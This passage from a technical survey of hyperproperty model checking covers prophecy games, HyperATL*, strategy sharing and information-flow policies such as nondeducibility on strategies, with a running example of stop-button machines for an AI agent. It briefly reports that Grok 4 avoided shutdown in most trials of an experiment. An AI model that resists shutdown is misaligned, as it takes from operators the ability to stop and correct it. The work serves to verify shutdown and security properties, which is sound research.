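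Adding prophecies removes much of the game's advantage when the method is fully automatic. The automaton must also check whether the refuter's announcements come true, and making it deterministic can require exponentially many states. In the worst case, HyPro's algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the size of the system, more than the automata-based algorithm needs. Beutner and Finkbeiner expected tools based on complementation to outperform HyPro, and released one, AutoHyper, the following year. Prophecies are more promising when a user who understands the system suggests them, or when a tool can find the few that matter without listing all the candidates.

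### Other quantifier orders

Some useful requirements start with an existential quantifier. "In some run, an observer knows the secret" is one of them, because to know something is for it to be true in every run that looks the same to the observer. For such formulas, the game can give the wrong answer. Swap the quantifiers in the first counterexample:

∃π. ∀π′. X a_π ↔ a_π′

This formula is false on the two-state system. Whatever run we fix as π, *a* is either true or false at its step 1, and some run π′ starts with the opposite value. But the verifier still wins the game by waiting to see whether the refuter starts π′ with *a* and then copying that value at step 1 of π. The verifier knows too much here, since π should not depend on π′, whereas in for-all-exists games it may know too little. A 2025 paper by Beutner and Finkbeiner uses a similar formula to explain this problem.

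The 2025 paper repairs this by giving each run its own player and restricting what the players can see. Each player sees only its own run and those quantified before it. In a formula starting with ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π₃. ∃π₄, player 2 sees only the states of π₁ and π₂, while player 4 sees those of all four runs. The automaton's state is hidden because it depends on all the runs. If two histories look the same to a player, its strategy must choose the same move after both. The players choosing the existential runs form a coalition, and the formula is true if they have strategies that together win against all behaviours of the other players. When the formula is for-all-exists, this game is the same as the original.

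In the swapped example, player 1 sees only its own run, so it must in effect fix the whole run in advance. The refuter can then choose a run that does not match, and player 1 loses, which is the correct result.

In general, no algorithm can decide whether a coalition with partial information has a winning strategy. But this game has hierarchical information, meaning we can order the players so that each one sees everything the previous ones see, and the problem is decidable for such games.

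Even without prophecies, the new game is complete for exists-for-all formulas. The existential players see none of the universal runs, so their strategies amount to a fixed choice of runs, as the formula requires. The game also gives a complete way to check for-all-exists formulas, because their negations are exists-for-all formulas. However, algorithms for games with partial information usually track sets of positions that a player cannot tell apart, and there can be exponentially many of these sets, as in the complement.

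With more alternations, the players may again need prophecies, and each prophecy must be hidden from players who should not have the information. For example, if player 2 learned something about the future of π₃, π₂ could depend on a run that the formula chooses later. Beutner and Finkbeiner put the announcements about π₃ on π₃ itself, where player 2 cannot see them. They proved that this is sound and conjectured that suitable prophecies always exist.

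Winter and Zimmermann proved completeness for a closely related game. Their theorem covers every order of quantifiers and also HyperQPTL, an extension of HyperLTL that can express all ω-regular matching conditions. Their prophecies concern only universally chosen runs, and each player sees only those about runs quantified before its own. Constructing prophecies that reveal nothing else requires complementing automata, which the game was meant to avoid, and it is an open question whether a complete method can do without it.

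### Strategies as certificates

If a for-all formula is false, a model checker can show a few runs that violate it. Evidence that a for-all-exists formula is true is less simple, because it must include a witness for every run, and there may be infinitely many runs. A winning strategy provides all these witnesses in a finite form. For matched stop on machine H, the strategy is "press the button, with the channel in the same condition as in the given run".

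A separate program can check the strategy, so we don't have to trust the one that found it. We let the strategy control the witness copy, so the only remaining choices are those in the given run. The formula then becomes a for-all formula, which an ordinary model checker can check by self-composition. Checking a strategy this way is usually much easier than finding one. An engineer can also write a strategy by hand and use a tool to confirm that it works.

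Coenen and colleagues added this check to MCHyper, the model checker for hardware circuits. One test used a car's emission control program, in a clean version and a "doped" version altered to cheat. It required that large changes in the output occur only after large changes in the input. MCHyper took between 1.8 and 160.1 seconds on models with 17 to 25 latches. Another test checked symmetry between processes in the Bakery protocol, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. For the five-process version, which has 90 latches, MCHyper took less than eight minutes per requirement.

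Earlier studies had replaced these requirements with stronger for-all formulas, whose correctness needed a separate argument. MCHyper checked the original requirements in about the same time. Coenen and colleagues add that many cases need no prophecies, and that the incompleteness of their method never caused a problem in the experiments.

When a strategy uses prophecies, the certificate includes them, so the user can see which future events the witness depends on. For the pad, the prophecy shows that the witness's hidden bit depends only on whether the next secret and the next output differ.

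*Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and Göbl, 2025) presents HyGaViz, a browser tool in which the user plays the refuter against a strategy the tool has computed. One example is noninference, in which the witness run has a dummy secret. When the user moves the given run to a state where the secret is true, the tool moves the witness run to one where it is false, and both runs then produce the same output. The user can go back and try other moves to see how the strategy responds. If the formula needs prophecies, the user must first supply them and then announce at every step whether each one holds. When a later move contradicts an announcement, HyGaViz points out the contradiction and returns the user to an earlier position. The tool draws every state on the screen, so it suits only small systems.

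## HyperATL*: the alternative run as the outcome of a strategy

In the verification game, one player makes every choice in the witness run, so a win proves that a suitable run exists but not who could bring it about. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties*, trace the problem to HyperLTL's quantifiers, which treat the whole system as either fully controllable or fully adversarial. They introduce HyperATL*, in which each quantifier names a coalition of players. The coalition must have a strategy that produces a suitable run whatever the other players do.

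### Players and coalitions

HyperATL* describes a system as a concurrent game structure, which has states and labels like a Kripke structure, plus a finite set of players and a finite set of moves. At each step every player picks a move, and the current state and the moves determine exactly one next state, so all branching comes from the players' choices. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single player, who picks the next state.

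A player's strategy is a function from finite histories of states to moves. Players normally move at the same time, but Beutner and Finkbeiner also allow moves in stages, so that later players see what earlier players chose in the same step. Once the members of a coalition fix their strategies, the outcomes are all the runs that can happen when the other players move as they like.

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL* (Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, 2002), has a quantifier for this. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in A have strategies such that every outcome satisfies ψ. But ATL* cannot compare runs, for the same reason that CTL* cannot, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ is equivalent to ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ.

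HyperATL* adds names for runs:

φ ::= ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ | a_π | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Only the quantifier is new. Let Π record which run each variable currently stands for. Then

Π ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ if and only if ∃F. ∀p ∈ out(s, F). Π[π ↦ p] ⊨ φ

Here F contains one strategy for each player in A, and out(s, F) is the set of outcomes that start in state s. Π[π ↦ p] is the same record as Π, except that π stands for the run p. For quantifiers at the front of a formula, s is the initial state. For a quantifier that follows a temporal operator, s is the current state of the most recently quantified run.

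The ordinary quantifiers ∃π and ∀π are the extreme cases. If A contains all the players, their strategies leave exactly one outcome, and any run of the system can be that outcome. "The players have strategies such that every outcome satisfies φ" then means the same as "some run satisfies φ", so ∃π is the quantifier for the full coalition. If A is empty, no player's strategy is fixed and every run is an outcome, so ∀π is the quantifier for the empty coalition. HyperATL* therefore contains HyperLTL. It also contains ATL*.

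The dual quantifier Aπ. φ abbreviates ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ¬φ. It means that the players in A cannot avoid φ, in the sense that whatever strategies they choose, φ holds for at least one outcome.

### Who can stop the agent

The stop-button machines become game structures whose players are the operator, the channel and the agent. Since moves determine the next state, we add a blank state before step 0, in which the operator and the channel make their choices. The agents of K and H follow fixed rules, so their moves make no difference. In machine N the channel has no choice, and after a press the agent chooses between halting and working.

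Consider the requirement that for every run, the operator and the agent together have a strategy that leads to a press and a halt:

∀π. ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π′. press_π′ ∧ X halt_π′

The formula is false on K because, although the operator can press, the channel is outside the coalition and may drop the signal, in which case the agent works. It is true on N, where the operator presses and the agent chooses to halt. It is also true on H, where a press leads to a halt whatever the channel does.

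The body of this formula doesn't mention π, so ∀π has no effect. We can add a comparison by requiring success only when the channel is in the same condition as in π:

∀π. ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π′. (deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) → (press_π′ ∧ X halt_π′)

With an ordinary existential quantifier, this implication would be nearly useless, because any run with a different channel condition would satisfy it. Here the coalition does not control the channel, so it cannot satisfy the implication by choosing a different condition. The verdicts on K, N and H are still false, true and true. If we replaced the implication with "and", H would fail, because the coalition cannot force the channel to match.

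Changing the coalition changes the question. The table gives the verdicts for the body press_π ∧ X halt_π with four quantifiers.

| Quantifier | Meaning | K | N | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃π | All three players together can bring about a stop | true | true | true |
| ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π | They can do so whatever the channel does | false | true | true |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩π | The operator can do so alone | false | false | true |
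| agentπ | The agent cannot rule out a stop | true | false | true |

Machine N shows that an agent can be able to comply without being disposed to. The operator and the agent have a joint strategy because the agent is able to comply, but the agent need not use that strategy, and in N2 it doesn't. The same can be true of real systems. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 avoided shutdown in most trials but not all, so it was evidently able to comply.

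A safety requirement on the agent should therefore exclude the agent from the coalition. The operator alone should be able to stop the agent, with the agent among the opponents. On these three machines, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩π. press_π ∧ X halt_π gives the same verdicts as guaranteed stop, the requirement that every run with a press leads to a halt. But when no run has a press, the strategic formula is false, whereas guaranteed stop holds vacuously.

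To examine a particular agent's disposition, we have to put its strategy into the model. The agent then has no choices left, so what it can do is the same as what it would do. If N's agent always halts after a press, only N1 and N3 remain, and all four formulas hold. If it always keeps working, only N2 and N3 remain, and all four formulas fail.

### What the coalition knows

In a formula ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′. φ, the run π is complete before the players in A choose their strategies, so they can use anything about π, including its future. On π′, however, they have to respond to the other players step by step, without knowing what those players will do later.

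Square brackets around several quantifiers make the games run in parallel. In [∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′] φ, the two runs grow together, and the players in A see only the steps already taken in each. The formula [∀π. ∃π′] φ expresses exactly the verification game, so HyperATL* can express both a for-all-exists requirement and the game-based method of checking it.

The bracketed formula implies the one without brackets. If the players in A have a winning strategy for the parallel game, they can follow the same strategy on π′ when given a complete run π, by reading π one step at a time and ignoring the steps still to come. The converse fails because, as in the verification game, the right move on π′ may depend on how π continues.

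### The scheduler that cannot see the next secret

In an example by Beutner and Finkbeiner, a scheduler needs foresight to be sure of avoiding information leaks. At each step it picks one of two subprograms, EVEN or ODD, which then reads the next secret number. EVEN leaks information unless the number is even, and ODD leaks unless it is odd.

To make the leak concrete, suppose each subprogram outputs 0 if the number is of the kind it expects and 1 if it is not. The system then satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI), which requires a witness run that combines the secrets of a run π with the outputs of a run π′. Since both runs are complete, we can work out from them which schedule produces the witness. For secrets 4, 7, 2 and outputs 0, 0, 0, the schedule is EVEN, ODD, EVEN. For the same secrets and outputs 1, 0, 0, it is ODD, ODD, EVEN.

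A real scheduler has to choose EVEN or ODD before the subprogram reads the number. The number may then turn out to have the other parity, so no strategy based on past secrets can guarantee the output 0 even once. The program does leak information if the scheduler follows a fixed rule, such as alternating between the subprograms, because an outsider who knows the rule can work out from each output whether the secret was even.

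Strategic noninterference rules such systems out. It treats the system as a game in which one player picks the secrets and another, here the scheduler, resolves the remaining nondeterminism:

∀π. ⟨⟨scheduler⟩⟩π′. G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

For every run π, the scheduler must be able to reproduce π's outputs in a second run π′, whatever secrets arrive there. It may know all of π, but not the future secrets of π′. The example fails this requirement. Let π be a run that outputs 0 forever. Whichever subprogram the scheduler picks on π′, the secret player can supply a number of the wrong kind, which makes the output 1.

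If the system has public inputs too, a third player picks them. That player joins the coalition and copies the public inputs of π:

∀π. ⟨⟨scheduler, public⟩⟩π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that strategic noninterference implies GNI, provided that the input players can pick any input at every step. The proof starts with any two runs, π for the secrets and π′ for the public inputs and outputs. By strategic noninterference, the scheduler and the public player have strategies whose outcomes all agree with π′ on everything public. If the secret player copies the secrets of π step by step, the resulting run has π's secrets and π′'s public behaviour, so it is the witness GNI requires. The scheduler example shows that the converse is false.

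We can also impose conditions on the scheduler. For example, to require that it run both subprograms infinitely often, we add G F even_π′ ∧ G F odd_π′ to the body, where *even* and *odd* indicate which subprogram is running. This rules out strategies that win only by neglecting one subprogram.

The strategic requirement is too strict for some systems. The scheduler example has the same structure as the one-time pad, with the scheduler's choice as the key, so the pad also fails strategic noninterference, even though a pad with a random, hidden key reveals nothing. Players in HyperATL* have deterministic strategies and see the whole state, so the logic cannot represent a key that is both random and hidden from the person who enters the secret. A related policy, nondeducibility on strategies, deals with whether that person can see the key.

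### Checking by alternating automata

The algorithm for HyperATL* removes quantifiers from the inside out, like the one for HyperLTL. For a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ψ, it builds an automaton that reads the outer runs and accepts them if the players in A have a strategy that guarantees ψ for the resulting run π. The automaton is alternating, so at each step it can choose a move for every player in A and then split into one branch for each combination of moves by the others.

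Take ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π. press_π ∧ X halt_π. On machine K, the operator's two options and the channel's two responses give

(accept ∧ reject) ∨ (reject ∧ reject)

The first bracket covers a press, after which the run is accepted if the channel delivers the signal and rejected if the channel drops it. Without a press, both branches reject. The whole expression evaluates to "reject", so the formula is false. On H, the first bracket becomes (accept ∧ accept), and the formula is true. On N, the agent chooses after a press and is in the coalition, so the first bracket is (accept ∨ reject) and the formula is again true.

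Before this step, the algorithm has to make the automaton for ψ deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton may guess how a run will continue, but in a game the opponents' later moves lead to many different continuations, and a guess made before they branch would have to be right for all of them. Making an alternating automaton deterministic can increase its size doubly exponentially, whereas an ordinary quantifier needs only a nondeterministic automaton, for which the increase is singly exponential.

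Beutner and Finkbeiner give complexity bounds for formulas whose quantifiers all come at the start, *k* of them strategic and *l* of them plain (∀ or ∃). Here *m*-EXPTIME and *m*-EXPSPACE limit time and memory, respectively, to a tower of *m* exponentials, so 0-EXPTIME is polynomial time and 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE.

- In the size of the formula, the problem is in (2*k* + *l*)-EXPTIME. If there is at least one plain quantifier, it is complete for (2*k* + *l* − 1)-EXPSPACE.
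- In the size of the system, with at least one strategic quantifier, it is in (2*k* + *l* − 2)-EXPTIME. If the outermost quantifier is plain, it is complete for (2*k* + *l* − 3)-EXPSPACE.

Strategic noninterference uses a plain quantifier followed by a strategic one. Model checking such formulas is 2-EXPSPACE-complete in the size of the formula and PSPACE-complete in the size of the system, compared with EXPSPACE and PSPACE for for-all-exists HyperLTL formulas. Replacing "there exists a run" with "the scheduler has a strategy" thus adds an exponential to the worst-case complexity in the size of the formula, but not in the size of the system. If the strategic quantifier comes first, the known upper bound in the size of the system rises to exponential time.

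The proof that these resource requirements are unavoidable uses a counting game. One player must write out the successive values of a very large binary counter, and the opponent may challenge any bit as wrong. Since the first player doesn't know which bit the opponent will challenge, the only winning strategy is to count correctly. Each strategic quantifier makes the longest possible counter doubly exponentially longer, and a counter of that length can measure out the memory of a simulated computer.

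Checking is much easier when brackets enclose all the quantifiers, because it reduces to solving a single parity game. It then takes polynomial time in the size of the system and is 2-EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula.

### Four programs and four policies

Beutner and Finkbeiner's prototype, hyperatlmc, checks formulas of this bracketed kind. They tested it on four small programs, each of which runs in an endless loop:

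- FLIP reads a secret bit and then flips its output, whatever the secret is.
- PUBLIC reads a public and a secret bit and bases its output on the public one alone.
- RANDOM reads a secret bit and then outputs an arbitrary bit.
- GUESS decides whether to output the next secret bit or its opposite, and only then reads the bit. It is a one-bit version of the scheduler example.

The policies become more permissive from left to right in the table. "Same output" requires all runs to have identical outputs. "Determined by public input" is observational determinism, the formula introduced earlier. In simulation security, two runs advance together and their secrets may differ freely. The scheduler must keep the second run's outputs equal to the first's as long as the public inputs match, and it may see one step ahead on the first run. The last policy is the game version of GNI, in which the player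 who builds the witness run sees three steps ahead. Each cell gives the verdict and the time in milliseconds reported by Beutner and Finkbeiner.

| Program | Same output | Determined by public input | Simulation security | GNI with lookahead 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | holds, 12 | holds, 11 | holds, 12 | holds, 31 |
| PUBLIC | fails, 41 | holds, 33 | holds, 34 | holds, 112 |
| RANDOM | fails, 21 | fails, 33 | holds, 31 | holds, 88 |
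| GUESS | fails, 57 | fails, 41 | fails, 54 | holds, 123 |

The programs were designed to distinguish the policies, and each one fails exactly one more policy than the program above it. RANDOM and GUESS can produce the same outputs, but RANDOM makes its free choice after reading the secret, so the scheduler can always match the required output. GUESS chooses before reading the secret, so it passes only when the player can look ahead. Beutner and Finkbeiner note that the lookahead must be at least two steps.

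These times come from programs with a few one-bit variables, so they are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on larger software. The tool also cannot check strategic noninterference as written above, because that formula has no brackets.

### Runs that advance at different speeds

All the comparisons so far match each step of one run with the same-numbered step of the other, which is often too rigid for software. Suppose a program repeatedly reads a secret bit and flips its output, but uses an extra temporary variable when the bit is 0. Every run outputs the same sequence of values, but the changes happen at slightly different times. Under a step-by-step comparison, this is a violation even if no outsider could notice the delay.

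HyperATL* can allow for such delays without any new operators. We add a player, *sched*, who decides at each step whether the system moves on or stays where it is, and a fact *stut* that is true whenever it has stayed. *Sched* moves last, so it knows what the next step would be. The requirement becomes

[⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π′] G F ¬stut_π ∧ G F ¬stut_π′ ∧ G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

For any two runs, *sched* must be able to delay them so that their outputs always agree. The first two conditions prevent it from freezing a run forever. The brackets let it see both runs at once and coordinate the delays. In the example, if exactly one run is about to change its output, *sched* keeps the outputs equal by holding that run back until the other is ready to change too.

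Hyperatlmc took 54 milliseconds to reject the step-by-step version and then 97 milliseconds to confirm that the example satisfies this requirement. In Beutner and Finkbeiner's 2021 tests, the checking time grew from 0.8 to 3.4 and then to 20.8 seconds as they increased the number of bits in the variables.

When a requirement has a premise, *sched* can win by making the premise false, so that the requirement holds vacuously. For example, if outputs have to agree only when the public inputs agree, *sched* can delay one run so that its inputs no longer line up with the other's. Beutner and Finkbeiner prevented this by marking the points at which a program reads an input and requiring *sched* to keep the marks aligned.

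Asynchronous HyperLTL, a different logic, quantifies over delays directly. Once the runs are fixed, a formula states that the matching condition holds for some way of advancing them, or for every way. The delays can therefore depend on the whole future of both runs, whereas *sched* must choose them based only on the past and the next step. If *sched* has a winning strategy, suitable delays exist. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove the converse for two universally quantified runs and a restricted class of conditions, which compare the runs only by requiring both to pass through the same sequence of values.

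No algorithm can model check asynchronous HyperLTL in general, even on finite systems. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) show in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding the truth of arbitrary statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which is far harder than the halting problem. Deciding whether any set of runs satisfies a formula is easier, because a satisfiable formula always has a countable set of runs that satisfies it, whereas a finite system can have uncountably many runs and a model checker has to account for all of them. When the formula asks for some suitable way of advancing the runs, this satisfiability problem is exactly as hard as for ordinary HyperLTL, though still undecidable. HyperATL* avoids these difficulties by giving up foresight about delays, and model checking remains decidable for the whole logic.

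### Players that share a strategy

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, apply these ideas to groups of artificial agents. One use is to compare what different coalitions can achieve. In their example, a scheduler can grant work to two workers. Work starts one step after a grant if both workers have requested it, but two steps after if only one has. The following formula requires that the scheduler and both workers can start work strictly sooner than the scheduler and the first worker can on their own:

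⟨⟨sched, W1, W2⟩⟩π. sched, W1π′. ¬work_π′ U (¬work_π′ ∧ work_π)

The formula is true. All three together can start work after one step. Whatever the scheduler and W1 do, W2 may decline to make a request, and then work cannot start before the second step.

The same pattern can measure how far a stop button depends on the agent's cooperation:

⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩π. operatorπ′. ¬halt_π′ U (¬halt_π′ ∧ halt_π)

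It requires that the operator can bring about a halt sooner with the agent's help than without it. Only machine N satisfies it. On H, the operator needs no help, and on K, even the operator and agent together cannot guarantee a halt.

The extended logic, HyperATL*_S, adds sharing constraints. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π. φ means the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ, except that ξ lists pairs of players who must follow the same strategy. Suppose an engineer wants to install one program on a whole team of robots and asks whether this slows the team down. If ξ pairs every robot in A with every other, the requirement that it doesn't is

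⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ π. Aπ′. ¬target_π′ U target_π

With a shared strategy, the robots reach the target at least as early as they can guarantee with separate ones.

Another of their examples concerns competence. An agent cannot be expected to reach its goal when the inputs make that impossible. A "good-enough" strategy reaches the goal whenever any run with the same inputs does:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π. ∀π′. (G (in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ F goal_π′) → F goal_π

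This partly translates the clause that an agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently, if we accept a yes-or-no goal. As with the stop button, it shows only that the agent has such a strategy.

Sharing applies to players within a single run. Neither HyperATL* nor HyperATL*_S can require one strategy to produce several runs that stand in a given relation to each other, because each quantifier chooses strategies afresh. Beutner and Finkbeiner imposed this limit deliberately. A logic without it could express the synthesis problem for HyperLTL, which is undecidable even for simple formulas with only universal quantifiers. (Every HyperATL*_S formula translates into the more expressive *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024).)

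Model checking remains decidable with sharing constraints. The automaton considers only combinations of moves in which players who share a strategy make the same move. For *n* nested quantifiers, the algorithm takes at most 2*n*-fold exponential time. Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented it in the tool HyMASMC, which handles all of HyperATL*_S.

No other tool could check these comparisons between runs, so HyMASMC was first compared with an existing tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], on an ordinary ATL* requirement that a scheduler has a strategy under which no process waits forever. The times are in seconds.

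| Processes | Reachable states | MCMAS-SL[1G] | HyMASMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 21 | 6.64 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 49 | 322.7 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 113 | over an hour | 347.1 |

HyMASMC scaled better, but it still took almost six minutes on a system with 113 reachable states.

To test HyMASMC on comparisons between runs, Beutner and Finkbeiner used twelve existing models of multi-agent systems and five formula patterns, including the three for faster coalitions, shared strategies and good-enough strategies. They generated 20 random formulas from each pattern for each model. On nine of the models, every pattern took less than one second on average. The scheduling model with four processes took 24 to 32 seconds on average, hardly longer than the ATL* requirement had taken. On the largest model, a software development process with about 15,000 states, HyMASMC did not finish any of the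 formulas. Many of the random formulas would make no sense as requirements on these systems, so the results are evidence about speed rather than usefulness.

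## What the environment is assumed to know and choose

On machine K, whether a press stops the agent depends on the channel, and the formulas so far make very different assumptions about it. Under a plain existential quantifier, the channel delivers the signal whenever delivery is needed to satisfy the formula. In a HyperATL* game with the channel outside the coalition, the channel may drop every signal. The same issue arises for the whole environment, which is every part of a system that the agent and its operator do not control, such as users, networks and attackers. A requirement can hold under one assumption about the environment and fail under another, even if the formulas that express them look almost the same.

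### An environment that cooperates

In HyperATL*, ∃π is the quantifier for the coalition of all players, so it chooses the environment's moves too. Possible stop requires only that at least one run has a press followed by a halt, so it would hold on machine K even if the channel delivered one signal in a million. A false verdict is much more informative, because if no such run exists, no operator can stop the agent, even when the environment's moves are favorable.

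In a for-all-exists formula, the existential quantifier also ranges over the values of every input that the matching condition leaves open. For example, if the stop button needs electricity and the matching condition mentions only the channel, the witness run may have power even if the given run does not.

We can also assume cooperation for just one part of the environment. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (HyperSL), which gives strategies names and builds runs from them, has an example with a robot, an adversary that pushes it, and leftover nondeterminism that decides where the robot lands:

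∃x. ∀y. ∃z. (F goal_π) [π : (x, y, z)]

The square brackets define π as the run in which the robot follows strategy x, the adversary follows y, and z resolves the nondeterminism. The robot must reach its goal against every adversary, but it may assume that each push lands it somewhere favorable.

### An environment that repeats its inputs

Generalized noninterference (GNI) treats the secret inputs as a fixed sequence that the witness run must repeat step by step, whatever the system does. Matched stop treats machine K's channel the same way.

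This assumption suits inputs that do not depend on the system, such as the weather or a file written beforehand, but it suits people less well. Suppose an operator sends a second stop message only because the agent ignored the first. If the matching condition covers all later messages, the witness run must also contain the second message, even if the agent has already stopped in that run.

### An environment that reacts: the attack on the pad

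The one-time pad outputs o = h ⊕ b, where h is the secret input and b is a random hidden bit. It satisfies GNI. But if the person who enters h can see b first, they can send a bit c to the public side by entering h = c ⊕ b, since the machine then outputs (c ⊕ b) ⊕ b = c.

| Bit to send | Input if b = 0 | Input if b = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (run P1) | 1 (run P4) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (run P2) | 0 (run P3) | 1 |

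If the machine draws a fresh bit at every step, the same method sends a message of any length in plain text. The example goes back to J. Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson (1990). In their version, the machine shares b with the secret side over a private channel.

GNI misses the attack because it covers only fixed sequences of secrets. Both outputs are possible whether the secret side always enters 0 or always enters 1, but the strategy "enter the opposite of b" makes the output 0 impossible.

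The attacker need not be a disloyal employee. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, distinguish a passive observer, who only draws conclusions from what the public side can see, from an attacker who has planted a Trojan horse on the secret side. This malicious program chooses the secret inputs to pass information out.

Wittbold and Johnson proposed nondeducibility on strategies (NDS) to prevent such attacks. In the version of Cassez and colleagues, a strategy for the secret side chooses each input based on that side's view, meaning everything it has observed and entered so far. A system satisfies NDS if the set of possible public views is the same under every such strategy. Equivalently, no strategy can rule out a public view that is possible under another.

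The pad fails NDS if the secret side sees b, since the strategy for sending 1 rules out the output 0. If the secret side does not see b, it can only choose whether to enter 0 or 1. Both outputs remain possible with either choice, so the pad satisfies NDS.

NDS implies nondeducibility on inputs, a close relative of GNI that requires every public view to be compatible with every sequence of secret inputs of the same length. This follows because one possible strategy is to enter a fixed sequence of secret inputs regardless of what is observed, and under NDS every public view remains possible even with that strategy.

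In HyperATL*, Beutner and Finkbeiner write NDS as

¬∃π. ⟨⟨secret⟩⟩π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → F ¬(o_π ↔ o_π′)

The formula requires that, for every run π, the secret-input player has no strategy that makes the outputs of π′ differ from those of π at some step whenever the public inputs are the same. On the pad, if π is P1, which outputs 0, this player can make the output differ by sending 1. Players in HyperATL* see the whole state, so the pad fails the formula even if the real supplier of the secret input cannot see b.

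### When "cannot prevent" means "can guarantee"

NDS is closely related to strategic noninterference, which requires that, for any run π, the scheduler and the public-input player can guarantee a match with π's public behaviour. NDS instead requires that the secret player cannot prevent such a match.

The two requirements coincide in turn-based games, where only one player moves at a time and everyone sees every move. For each run π, such a game is determined, meaning that one side has a winning strategy. So if the secret player cannot prevent a match, the other players can guarantee one.

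When players move at the same time, it can happen that neither side is able to force its preferred result. The pad's two bits give an example if we let the scheduler choose b:

| Order of choices | GNI | NDS | Strategic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b first, then h | holds | fails | fails |
| both at once | holds | holds | fails |
| h first, then b | holds | holds | holds |

In the middle row, the secret player cannot rule out the output 0, because b may equal h, and the scheduler cannot guarantee it, because b may differ from h.

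### What the stronger requirement costs

Checking nondeducibility on inputs is PSPACE-complete in the model of Cassez and colleagues, and checking NDS is EXPSPACE-complete. Checking the HyperATL* formula, in which the secret player sees everything, needs only polynomial memory in the size of the system, by Beutner and Finkbeiner's bounds. So checking NDS takes exponentially more memory because it must account for what the secret player cannot see.

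Cassez and colleagues give a stricter requirement, a version of McCullough's restrictiveness, that implies NDS and is much easier to check, taking only polynomial time. It requires an unwinding relation, which pairs states and must pair the initial state with itself. Paired states must look the same to the public side. Whatever secret inputs arrive in the two states, every step from one must have a matching step from the other, with the same public input, so that the resulting states are also paired.

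The pad has no such relation. When b = 0, entering 0 outputs 0 and entering 1 outputs 1, so the state b = 0 cannot even be paired with itself. It cannot be paired with the state b = 1 either, because entering 0 there outputs 1. Some systems satisfy NDS without having an unwinding relation, so failing to find one does not prove that information leaks.

Some systems do not need the stronger requirement. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong (2006), in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, argued that users of interactive programs should be modelled as strategies, because conditions designed for non-interactive programs miss some leaks. But Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, showed that fixed input streams are enough if the program is deterministic. With given public inputs, a strategy that interacts with a deterministic program always enters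 the same secrets, so a fixed stream can achieve the same result. The attack on the pad, by contrast, needs a random bit that only the secret side can see.

### An environment that opposes the coalition

In HyperATL*, the players outside the coalition do not have to follow any strategy themselves. Their possible moves include every lucky guess, even about what the coalition is doing at the same moment. (Uncontrollable transitions, which a controller may not remove from a plant, play a similar role in controller synthesis.)

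Assuming that outsiders see the whole state is cautious, but the coalition's strategies see it too, which can overstate what the coalition is able to do. Suppose a machine picks a digit, keeps it hidden, and halts only if the operator enters that digit on the first try. The HyperATL* formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩π. F halt_π is true, because the operator's strategy can read the digit from the state. In practice, the operator can only guess, so a stop button that passes verification could still be useless to the operator.

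### Players who see only part of the state

A realistic strategy has to make the same move after any two histories that look the same to the player. This condition compares two runs, so acting under imperfect information is itself a hyperproperty. HyperATL* cannot express it, because it cannot require one strategy to produce two runs. HyperSL can, since a named strategy may appear in several runs. If x is the operator's strategy and y and y′ are strategies for the machine, the condition on x is

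∀y. ∀y′. ((X same) W ¬alike) [π₁ : (x, y), π₂ : (x, y′)]

Here *alike* is true when the current states of the two runs look the same to the operator, and *same* is true when the operator has just made the same move in both. The X is needed because each state records the moves that led to it. As long as the two runs have looked alike, the operator must make the same next move in both.

On the machine with the hidden digit, a run with the digit 3 and a run with the digit 7 look alike until the operator enters something. A strategy that enters 3 in the first run and 7 in the second therefore violates the condition. Every strategy that satisfies the condition halts the machine for at most one of the ten digits, so the operator cannot guarantee a halt.

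Another approach builds the restriction into the quantifiers. In strategy logic with imperfect information (SLii), ∃xᵒ means "there is a strategy x that uses only the observations o", where o specifies which states look the same. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proves that SLii and HyperSL can each express the other's model-checking problems, provided that no strategy quantifiers appear inside temporal operators. This holds even though SLii evaluates temporal formulas on one run at a time, while HyperSL can compare runs.

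To translate SLii into HyperSL, we replace ∃xᵒ with an ordinary ∃x and add the condition on look-alike histories. For ∀xᵒ, we make the condition a premise. We may also have to relabel the game so that every state has a unique label and records the latest moves.

The other direction uses self-composition. To compare two runs, we build a game from two copies of the original, each with its own set of players. A formula about two runs then becomes a formula about a single run of the combined game.

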